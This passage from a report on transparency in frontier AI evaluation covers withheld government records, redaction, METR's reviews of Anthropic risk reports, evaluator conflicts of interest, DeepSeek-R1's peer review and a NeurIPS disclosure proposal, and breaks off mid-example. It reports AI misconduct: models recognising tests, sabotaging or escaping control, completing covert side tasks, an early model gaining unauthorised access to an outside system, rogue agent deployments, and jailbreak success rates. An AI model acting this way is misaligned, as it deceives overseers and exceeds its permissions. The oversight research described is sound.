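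Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's list of the 30 withheld records. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. Most of the other records are messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" may use a model before its release. The government's reasons for withholding the framework include national security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the confidentiality of internal deliberations.

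If a developer says its model has been through this review, readers cannot tell what the review required. Some of the secrecy may be justified, since a list of the abilities that most worry the government could help an adversary. It is harder to see how every sentence could be dangerous to release, including any on timing or procedure. US law requires agencies to release the parts of a record that they can reasonably separate from the secret parts, and the government says this document has no such parts. A judge can read the document privately to check that claim, but Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on it as of early November.

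### Which details each reason covers

Developers have four main reasons for withholding details of their tests. All four are legitimate, but each covers only certain details.

| Reason | Details it can cover | Details it rarely covers |
|---|---|---|
| Help to attackers | Dangerous questions and answers, and working jailbreaks | Number of questions, scoring rule, confidence interval |
| Contamination | Unpublished questions and answer keys | How the designers wrote and checked the questions, and how people scored |
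| Trade secrets | Training methods and the code of a custom harness | Token limit, number of attempts, which tools the model had |
| Security | Blind spots in monitoring, and the layout of internal systems | Whether anyone tested the monitor, and on how many cases |

An attacker gains nothing from learning that a test had 200 questions or that its confidence interval ran from 35% to 47%. Publishing a numerical threshold is also usually harmless, but publishing the reason for choosing it may not be. If a developer set the threshold at 60% because one laboratory step stops most novices, naming that step could help an attacker prepare. The developer could still publish the 60% threshold, say that it reflects the score of a group of people, and describe that group.

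A breakdown of results can be more sensitive than the average. If safeguards block 99% of harmful requests overall but only 70% on one subject, a table of results by subject would show attackers which one to target. Details that are harmless separately can also be revealing together, so the Canadian guidance advises evaluators to consider what a reader could infer from everything they release.

Contamination is a risk mainly for the questions and answers, and only while the test is in use. Once a developer retires a test, it can publish the questions unless they are dangerous in themselves.

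Trade secrecy is the hardest reason for withholding information for outsiders to check, because only the company knows what its rivals would find valuable. It is a reasonable ground for withholding the code of a harness that took months to build, but a poor one for withholding the number of attempts or the token limit, which AISI and other outside testers publish for the same companies' models. Commercial sensitivity alone does not make an embarrassing score a trade secret.

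The most difficult conflict is between disclosure and security. A monitor's miss rate would help an intruder decide whether to risk an attempt, but readers need it to judge the claim that the monitor keeps the model safe. A developer could publish an upper limit, such as "misses fewer than 10% of test cases", and give an outside reviewer the exact rate and the types of case the monitor misses.

### Alternatives to full publication

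When a detail is too dangerous to publish, a developer can often publish something else that answers most of the reader's question. For a dangerous test set, the Canadian guidance suggests describing how the designers built and checked it, and perhaps adding synthetic examples, which are invented questions in the same style, such as one about a harmless organism instead of a pathogen. A developer can also publish redacted examples, which are real questions with the dangerous words removed. Either kind can show whether a test requires recall or planning, but readers have to trust that the examples are typical.

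Held-out questions help testers detect contamination. The tester publishes some questions, keeps the rest private, and compares a model's scores on the two sets. Suppose a tester publishes 100 of 500 questions, chosen at random, and a later model scores 80% on those and 70% on the other 400. The 95% confidence interval for the ten-point gap runs from about 1 to 19 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the model may well have seen the published questions or something close to them.

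There is no agreed share of questions to withhold. According to the Canadian guidance, it has to be large because developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training. The guidance also suggests that impartial outsiders keep the withheld questions. Even then, the questions may pass through the developer's servers whenever someone tests a model. In 2025 OpenAI offered not to retain outside testers' data where technically feasible, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

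A developer can also give different readers different amounts of detail. In the Canadian version of this approach, the public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as government institutes get more sensitive evidence, and the developer gets the full findings, including the vulnerabilities it needs to fix. One proposal for research papers also has three tiers.

Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, recommend deciding what to include by asking what is material. In company reporting, information is material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to change the decisions of the report's main users. They point out that benchmark scores may matter to researchers and customers but mean little to investors. By the same test, a confidence interval that crosses the safety threshold is material to anyone deciding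 whether to rely on the model. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which has published draft disclosure recommendations, and Allison-Hope advises the organization.

### Attestation and redactions

If the evidence has to stay secret, outside reviewers can examine it and publish an attestation. A useful attestation identifies the evidence the reviewers saw, the questions they tried to answer, and any ties they have to the developer. It also states findings specific enough to settle a particular doubt, such as "We read all 200 questions and found that the published examples are typical," rather than a general assurance such as "We reviewed the safety evidence and have no concerns."

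An attestation is worth less if the developer controls what the reviewer can say, because readers are relying on the reviewer instead of the developer. The Future of Life Institute describes OpenAI terms that allowed outside evaluators to publish tests of a released model without the company's approval. Under those terms, pre-release work was covered by a confidentiality agreement, and evaluators needed approval to publish it, possibly with redactions.

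METR used attestation to check redactions in a report by Anthropic on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage work or escape human control. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) judged the redactions by four criteria:

- **Scope:** What kind of information did the company remove, and how much?
- **Justification:** Is the reason it gave in public a good one?
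- **Balance:** Do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and the public's interest in openness?
- **Materiality:** Does any redaction bear on the reviewer's substantive disagreements with the report?

Anthropic attributed four of the five redactions to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive, and thought the public-safety label should also have mentioned operational security. It judged that publishing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving public understanding of the risk, but thought Anthropic could release part of one passage with little downside.

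METR's materiality test is narrower than the one in company reporting, because a redacted passage could matter to a reader's decision even if METR and Anthropic agree about it. METR partly addresses this under balance, and by stating that the redacted text had little influence on its conclusions.

The criteria also apply only to text that a company wrote and then removed. Anthropic privately answered more than two dozen questions from METR, and some of the answers led METR to drop or soften an objection. Readers of the public report saw neither those answers nor a redaction mark showing that something was missing. METR did not assess whether each piece of this information belonged in the report. SB 53 leaves a similar gap, because it requires developers to explain what they redact but not what they never include.

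## Review by outside evaluators

In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report arguing that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR, the nonprofit that estimates time horizons, reviewed that argument and published its findings on 8 May. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence for it inadequate, so it relied largely on evidence from elsewhere.

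### A survey of 16 employees

A model that could do researchers' jobs might greatly speed up progress in AI, or in dangerous fields such as weapons research. Because Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, the company relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its harness and tools. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines the survey in detail.

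The survey's lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 1% would have chosen the same answer as someone who put it at 45%, so the survey could not show that the chance was very low.

Five of the 16 people first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic did not question the people who had given the lowest answer, so the follow-up could only make the model look less capable. METR saw summaries of the follow-ups and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

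Anthropic then wrote, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." One of the five never directly answered the question, which readers could not have discovered from the public report. Anthropic told METR privately that this person "was clearly answering something different". In its original review, METR objected that the report had counted a missing response as a negative one. The accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-ups and one gave no direct answer.

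The wording of the survey may also have influenced the answers. Staff read at the start that the survey was a main input for ruling the next risk level in or out, and the questions in the key table were about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered this a minor issue and was more concerned about whether people can judge such things at all. In METR's 2025 trial of AI coding tools, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI but believed it had made them 20% faster.

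Sixteen people are too few, even with neutral wording and good judges. If 15 randomly chosen staff all answered no, up to 18% of all staff could still disagree, at 95% confidence.

METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument. Anthropic tried to rule out full automation of AI research, but progress could speed up dramatically before that point. For example, models might write all the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people only chose the research direction. METR thought Anthropic was probably right to treat AI research as an early indicator for other fields, but wanted an explicit argument for it.

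Most of the changes METR suggests would take little effort. Anthropic could let staff answer with any percentage, survey more of them, word the questions neutrally, and report how long each person had used the model. It could also track measures that might give earlier warning, such as how efficiently its algorithms use computing power.

### Separate grades

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) introduced a way of grading each major claim on three separate questions:

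- **Adequacy of information:** Does the report explain its evidence clearly, or could a little more disclosure easily settle an ambiguity?
- **Analytical rigour:** Does the reasoning support the claim, and does the report describe the strength of its evidence accurately?
- **Agreement:** Does METR believe the claim, given the report and any other evidence?

METR's May review uses three grades for the first two. "Sufficient" means there are at most minor issues. A "significant" issue creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim but does not overturn the report's key conclusion. A "critical" issue makes METR significantly disagree with that conclusion. The table shows how METR graded the main claims about Opus 4.6.

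| Claim | Rigour | Information | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is not at, or very close to, fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| That is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from this model, or a less capable Anthropic one, automating research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
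| The same would hold if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agree |

These grades come from an updated review, which assumes that Anthropic will correct its account of the survey. The original review found a significant issue with the information. METR published both versions and recommends the original, so readers can see what Anthropic first claimed. In the 2025 pilot, by contrast, Anthropic fixed many problems before publication. An earlier draft of that review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones.

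A single overall grade would have hidden that METR agreed with a conclusion it thought poorly supported. But the grades are not fully independent, because whether an issue counts as critical depends on whether METR still agrees with the conclusion. METR wrote that without outside evidence it would probably have asked for much more information, and would have called some issues critical if the answers had been inadequate. The word "significant" therefore makes Anthropic's own case look stronger than METR thought.

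The outside evidence consisted mainly of METR's tests of Opus 4.6 and several months of public use without credible reports that it had automated any dangerous field. Most of this evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model in February. METR's agreement in May is good evidence that the model was safe in this respect, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had enough evidence at release. The review did not apply to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, which came out in April.

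### The sabotage report

METR had reached a similar conclusion in March about Anthropic's separate report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage work or escape control. METR agreed that this risk was "very low but not negligible". Anthropic considered eight routes to catastrophe. METR fully agreed with the company's assessment of five and mostly agreed on the other three, though it found significant issues with the reasoning on those three.

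METR's main doubt was about evaluation awareness, the model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic had tested the model's behaviour largely in artificial scenarios and had not thoroughly analysed how far this awareness affected the results. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. Its second major objection was that the report contained little information about the upper limit of the model's abilities and relied mainly on a small staff survey to assess it.

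Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed. In response to private questions from METR, it later said that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This left METR slightly less worried about the ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

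As in May, METR based part of its confidence on the model's public record, saying it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. How much that record shows depends on how thoroughly people search for incidents. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real outside system in January. This happened during a test that was mistakenly connected to the internet, so it doesn't contradict what METR wrote about public use. But neither Anthropic nor METR knew about it for months.

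Anthropic found the fourth incident because of outside review. It had scanned about 141,000 transcripts in July and found three such incidents. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, it came across a set that the scan had missed, which included the fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

### Four companies at once

A review of one company's report tests the arguments that company chose to make. In a pilot exercise in early 2026 covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR instead set the question itself. It asked whether the AI agents these companies used internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

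The companies assessed in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored the models. The report sorts the evidence into means (what harm the companies' AI agents could do), motive (whether the agents might try) and opportunity (whether the companies' safeguards would stop them). It concludes that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make it very hard to shut down. METR expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

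The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could influence it in other ways. Any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing. They could also redact private information, and METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing text highly relevant to its conclusions. Some redactions therefore removed supporting detail from the report without a note.

METR acknowledged that it accepted these terms because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. It rarely pushed back on redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out weak claims is often good practice. But readers cannot tell from the report which company was the most careless, and that may be the most useful information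 for a regulator or customer.

### Review of the August risk report

Anthropic's next general risk report, published in August 2026, had no outside review when it came out. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested one but had not, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the blogger thezvi. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does include Claude's review of its misalignment assessment, but Claude is not an independent reviewer because it is Anthropic's own model.

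METR's reviews of two sections followed in the autumn. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was relatively lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was much more thorough. In it, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR disagreed with Anthropic more sharply here than in May, when it had accepted the company's view of what its model could do. Neither review covered the section on biological and chemical weapons.

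METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes the second review, which drew on eleven weeks of work at Anthropic between August and October. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff examined internal data and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They were studying the possibility of a large speed-up without full automation, which METR had accused Anthropic of overlooking in May.

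METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. The main evidence was an index combining many benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

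The confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty, since the choice of analysis alone can move the estimate from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent real research.

Inside access matters more for the August report than it did for Opus 4.6 because the report covers an unreleased model, "Model 2". thezvi describes Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and intended only for internal use. METR could check Anthropic's claims about Opus 4.6 against months of public experience with the model, but there is no such experience with Model 2.

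### Reviewing a capability claim from public evidence

Outside evaluators can review some claims without the developer's help. When Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, it cited a large increase in the model's hacking ability. Sceptics could reasonably suspect that this was marketing, since calling a model too dangerous to release makes it sound impressive.

In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, examined the public evidence. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

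Epoch AI's review found that "hacking ability" had covered two different skills, and that the public evidence supported a leap in only one of them. The distinction matters because an attacker can do damage by exploiting flaws that somebody else has already found. Epoch AI needed no permission for the review, and Anthropic had no control over the text. But a review of public evidence can't reveal a failed test that the developer never mentioned.

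### Access and control over publication

METR's terms with the companies changed considerably during 2026.

| METR publication | What METR could see | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and automated research, May | The report, a private supplement and answers to questions | Veto publication, or redact sensitive information |
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Internal models and private information from four companies | Redact private information, or withdraw silently |
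| Misalignment section, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto publication, or redact any part |
| Research acceleration, November | Extensive internal data, and interviews with staff | Redact private information |

Anthropic never used its veto on the two reviews where it had one, and made no redactions to them. A veto can still affect a review that the company allows, because the reviewer writes it knowing that harsh findings might never be published. If a company did block a review, the public might not know the review had taken place. METR's spring review reduced this risk because METR had permission throughout to say publicly that it was under way.

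In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

A developer that cannot veto an evaluator's report can still control what readers see, mainly through redaction. In the November assessment, METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but it reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster, which is plausible for an account of how a company speeds up its research. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and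 could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they cannot check the conclusions themselves.

Government testers can also lack the access they need. AISI, for example, could not properly check whether the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards worked. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concludes that the public has only OpenAI's word that the model is safe to release, and adds that developers have no obligation to act on government testers' findings.

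### Conflicts of interest

According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. The usual worry that auditors are paid by their clients therefore does not apply directly. METR still depends on Anthropic for access, because it can't study a company from the inside without permission, and developers can release models without METR's involvement.

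Personal ties are harder to avoid. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also considers METR too small for the task and notes that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. The October terms removed the veto but did not address this power to revoke. Stricter rules on personal ties would make qualified evaluators harder to find, since few people understand frontier models well and many of them have worked at the companies or know people who do.

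The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has tried to set a common standard, AEF-1. It sets minimum operating conditions for an independent evaluation, and evaluators complete a checklist to show whether they met them. Two central conditions are that the developer had no organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and that the evaluator clearly disclosed any relevant conflicts of interest.

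Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, compares AEF-1 with the rules of medical and scientific bodies and finds it weaker.

| What AEF-1 asks | What it misses, according to Bak-Coleman | A stricter rule elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Do staff on the evaluation currently work for the developer or a direct competitor? | Recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers | The journal *PNAS* counts interests from the previous 48 months |
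| Did the developer control the evaluator? | Control by a competitor, although the evaluator must disclose a competitor's shares | US heart-disease guideline panels stop members with ties to a competing product from voting on affected recommendations |
| Did the evaluator disclose relevant conflicts? | No specific question would catch shares given to a sibling | |

Bak-Coleman's examples are real. One METR evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic during the November assessment, but the checklist correctly recorded that nobody worked for both organizations. A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR contributed to the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but the report's checklist does not mention the earlier job. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025, though Bak-Coleman found no evidence that Anthropic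 has any control over it.

People involved in the forum had responded to an earlier post of Bak-Coleman's by pointing him to AEF-1. The best defence of the standard is that its general duty to disclose conflicts is broader than the checklist questions. METR did disclose the job discussions, which is how Bak-Coleman knew about them. But a general duty leaves evaluators to decide which of their ties are relevant, and a question about jobs and offers in the past four years would add one line to the form. Disclosure also does less than exclusion, because a reader who learns that an evaluator was negotiating for a job still has to guess whether the negotiations affected the findings.

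None of these examples shows that a tie changed a result. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic, including the one about the early warning threshold, are some evidence that it can criticise a company it depends on. The pressure from that dependence would show most clearly in what an evaluator leaves out, and METR has acknowledged leaving some things out of the Frontier Risk Report.

### Staff who talk to evaluators

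Outside reviewers get much of their information from a company's employees, who will be less forthcoming if they fear for their jobs. For the May review, METR's staff questioned Anthropic employees in a shared chat channel. In the 2025 pilot, METR asked whether anyone at Anthropic had blown the whistle over the report.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that he had been told the problem was how he communicated with it. In a letter, the three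 said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The public evidence does not show which account is right. A developer can have good reason to limit what staff tell outsiders, even approved evaluators. But if staff do not know what they may share, they will probably say less than the rules allow. An agreement between the developer and the evaluator could state what staff may share and protect anyone who follows it.

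David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October, calling the company's culture "broken". According to the outlet Digital Market Reports, OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. Robinson's role gives his criticism some weight, but it was about the culture and does not identify an error in any particular system card.

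### Proposals for audits

Most of these weaknesses arise because outside review is voluntary and each company negotiates its own terms. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues propose something closer to a financial audit. Independent auditors with deep and secure access to private information would verify a developer's safety and security claims and assess its systems and practices against relevant standards.

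The four AI Assurance Levels are meant to show readers how much an audit establishes. The lowest level is a time-limited audit of particular systems, while the highest involves continuous checking designed to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. METR's early reviews fell far short of the highest level. METR said that in its 2025 pilot it had to assume Anthropic was answering in good faith for many claims, and that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

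Companies have begun to accept the principle of outside review. Anthropic says it has signed a White House accord in which developers pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic also accepts that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

An audit requirement can achieve little if its scope is wrong. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that required employers to audit AI hiring tools. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A badly designed system could even protect companies more than the public, for instance by letting them advertise an audit that covered only their least worrying risks.

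Auditors need a definite claim and an accepted way to test it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that developers rarely make structured claims about the risk of losing control of AI that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. METR had complained in March that Anthropic never gave even a rough idea of how much misbehaviour would count as evidence of dangerous goals. Without such a threshold, an auditor with unlimited access could count every instance of misbehaviour and still not know whether the model had failed.

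## Peer review at journals and conferences

In September 2025, *Nature* published a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek about R1, a model that works through mathematics and programming problems step by step. R1 is probably the first major language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Unlike an outside evaluator such as METR, a journal can delay a paper until its authors supply missing information.

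DeepSeek released R1 in January. It submitted the paper on 14 February, and eight reviewers examined it over several rounds, according to *DeepSeek sets example for AI firms to have work peer reviewed* (2025).

### What review added to the DeepSeek-R1 paper

In response to the reviewers, DeepSeek toned down language that made the model sound human and clarified what kinds of data it had trained the model on and how safe the model was. It denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, as some people suspected it had, but accepted that R1's base model had learned from web text, including whatever AI-written text was already there. Lewis Tunstall, one of the reviewers, said he could not be completely sure of DeepSeek's answer, but other laboratories' attempts to replicate the method suggested that it works without such copying. DeepSeek did not publish the training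 data, so reviewers could judge only whether the answer was plausible.

More exchanges like these are becoming public. *Nature* used to let authors choose whether to publish their reviewers' reports, but it now publishes them automatically for accepted papers submitted on or after 16 June 2025 (Nature, 2025).

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) explains how DeepSeek tried to prevent contamination. The company deleted any training text that shared ten consecutive words or tokens with a test question or its solution. In mathematics alone, this removed about six million texts. DeepSeek acknowledges that the filter cannot catch reworded questions, so scores on benchmarks from before 2024 may be too high. The supplement also includes results from recent mathematics competitions, which are a stronger check when the questions are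 newer than the training data.

DeepSeek gives the temperature (0.6), the maximum length of an answer (32,768 tokens) and sample prompts for its benchmarks. Most of the published results that Ghosh and colleagues collected lacked the temperature and maximum length.

The supplement's safety report runs to about ten pages. At least part of it must have been written during the review, because DeepSeek copied some of the comparison scores from a public leaderboard in April 2025. For its own test, the company wrote 1,120 questions in Chinese and English on subjects such as discrimination, crime and self-harm, and combined them with 2,232 jailbreak templates. GPT-4o graded the answers, and DeepSeek says its grades matched human ones on more than 95% of a sample.

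| Share of unsafe answers | R1 alone | R1 with DeepSeek's filter | Four rival models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions | 25.2% | 8.5% | 9.0% to 22.0% |
| Questions with a jailbreak | 85.9% | 4.3% | 12.1% to 30.4% |

The filter checks each conversation against a list of keywords and sends suspicious ones to another DeepSeek model for review. It protects DeepSeek's own service, but anyone can download R1 and run it without the filter. People had downloaded the model 10.9 million times from Hugging Face by the time the paper appeared. The 85.9% figure applies to these users unless they build a similar filter, as DeepSeek recommends.

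This is good reporting, the kind Bowen and colleagues asked for when they urged developers to publish results with and without safeguards. The conclusions are less careful. DeepSeek writes that R1 "performs exceptionally well" on questions about illegal behaviour, and even after eight reviewers and several rounds of revision, it does not add "with the filter". R1 gave unsafe answers to 6.6% of those questions with the filter, its best result in any category, and to 28.9% without it, the worst result of any model in the table.

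### What stayed missing

The safety report covers harmful content but does not measure whether R1 could give someone real help with a biological weapon or a cyber attack. A developer could therefore pass review at a leading journal without the dangerous-capability tests that the largest American developers routinely publish.

Subbarao Kambhampati, another of the reviewers, praised DeepSeek for its openness. But he told Science News (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*) that a fixed set of questions cannot show whether a model is reasoning or recalling memorized answers. He also objected to treating R1's written "thoughts" as an explanation of how it reaches an answer. DeepSeek rewarded the model only for the final result, so dead ends on the way to a correct answer earned the same reward as useful steps.

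*Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, whose author also published a longer critique in the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence*, focuses on the training data. The supplement gives the number of mathematics and programming problems, but not exactly where the data came from, how DeepSeek collected it, or whether it raises problems of bias or copyright. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives the company zero for disclosing how it acquires data. The critique calls the safety tests very thorough but static, which is fair. They include jailbreak templates, but a real attacker would change tactics after each refusal.

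Review also came too late to affect the release. The paper appeared about eight months after the model, and nobody can withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. Outside tests were much quicker. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reported significant safety weaknesses in DeepSeek's models in February.

### What conferences already do

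Most machine learning research appears at conferences. NeurIPS, one of the largest, introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019 that asks authors whether they have provided details such as their code and data. Three other leading conferences, ICML, ICLR and ACL, later adopted it. Joelle Pineau and colleagues (2021), who ran the reproducibility programme, reported that the share of accepted NeurIPS papers with code rose from about half in 2018 to about three-quarters in 2019. NeurIPS also began encouraging authors to submit code in 2019, so the checklist may not explain the whole increase. Available code also doesn't guarantee that a result is correct.

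In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring a statement on ethics and social consequences, which made the possible harms of research part of review. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, awards badges to papers whose code and data are available, reviewed or validated. Authors can show proprietary material to reviewers without publishing it, and readers can see from the badge what kind of checking took place.

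A safety claim is not much more credible just because it appeared at NeurIPS. In 2014 and 2021, the conference sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other. The committees did better than chance, since NeurIPS accepts only about a quarter of submissions and a committee choosing at random would have rejected about three-quarters of the papers the other accepted.

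### A standard for safety claims

In May 2026 Vishwarupe and colleagues proposed that NeurIPS set specific requirements for papers that make safety claims about frontier models. They argue that in most of machine learning, more important claims come with more evidence that others can check, but that in frontier safety they often come with less. A paper on image recognition usually comes with code and a fixed test set, while a paper reporting a refusal rate may give only the final percentage, and a red-teaming summary may describe no method. Claims that a model poses little risk to society are the hardest to trace to evidence.

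The ranking is the researchers' own judgement, informed by transparency scores and studies of attack success rates. The ranking also has an innocent explanation, because the tests behind the most important claims are often the most dangerous to publish. The researchers accept this, and their proposal is mostly an attempt to get such tests checked without publishing them.

A paper is covered if it makes a safety claim about a model whose training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. A paper on a smaller model is covered if it reports a test for help with weapons of mass destruction, autonomous hacking, self-replication or strategic deception, whatever the result. Papers that justify the release of a model meant for wide use are also covered. Purely descriptive scores are exempt.

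The authors of a covered paper would complete a claim inventory. For each safety claim, they would list the evidence that a reader needs to evaluate it and say how much of that evidence they will disclose. They would also add a scope statement that specifies:

- which version of the model they tested, and whether it was the released one
- whether the test took place offline or in real use
- which parts of the system were present, such as monitoring or human review
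- what remains uncertain, including errors by the judge and the effects of evaluation awareness

The amount of disclosure then limits how strong a claim the paper can make.

| Disclosure | When it applies | What the authors provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Publication adds no serious risk | Prompts, code, scoring rules and model version, in enough detail to rerun the test | An ordinary empirical conclusion |
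| Controlled | Publication would be risky, but confidential review is possible | The full evidence to a confidential panel or approved auditors, and a summary to the public | A strong but qualified conclusion |
| Restricted | Even confidential review is not possible | A public explanation of why | Background only, never a claim that a model is below a threshold or fit for release |

Under the last row, a developer can keep a test completely secret but can't use it to argue that the model is safe. This is the best idea in the proposal because it discourages secrecy without forcing anyone to publish dangerous material.

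NeurIPS would add only five questions to its checklist in the first year. The first is whether the paper makes a frontier safety claim, and authors who answer no can skip the rest. The others cover disclosure, the evidence provided, scope and statistical uncertainty. A full inventory might take several hours. Ordinary reviewers would check that it is complete and coherent, and pass specialised questions to experts.

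The confidential panel would start as a pilot in the second year. It would have five to seven members with three-year terms and would review at most five papers per cycle. Each paper would take an estimated 40 to 60 hours, for a total of 200 to 300 hours per cycle of five papers. Depending on the subject, a government AI institute, an evaluator such as METR or an academic laboratory would host the review on secure systems and log all access. Members could not keep copies. They would publish a statement of 200 to 500 words on whether the evidence supports the claim. For claims without hazardous content, a single expert could replace the panel.

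From the third year, accepted papers would carry one of three labels: "Publicly Reproducible", "Confidentially Reviewed" or "Restricted Claim". Authors who justify their choice of disclosure poorly would have to revise the paper. If they refuse a lower category, the conference would describe the claim as weaker in its summary of the reviews. It would reject a paper outright if its authors had asked for confidential review without a good-faith reason.

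### The invented submission

Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the process with an imaginary paper. Its title says that a form of refusal training keeps the help that a model called Frontier-7B gives with weapons of mass destruction below a critical threshold. The paper makes three claims:

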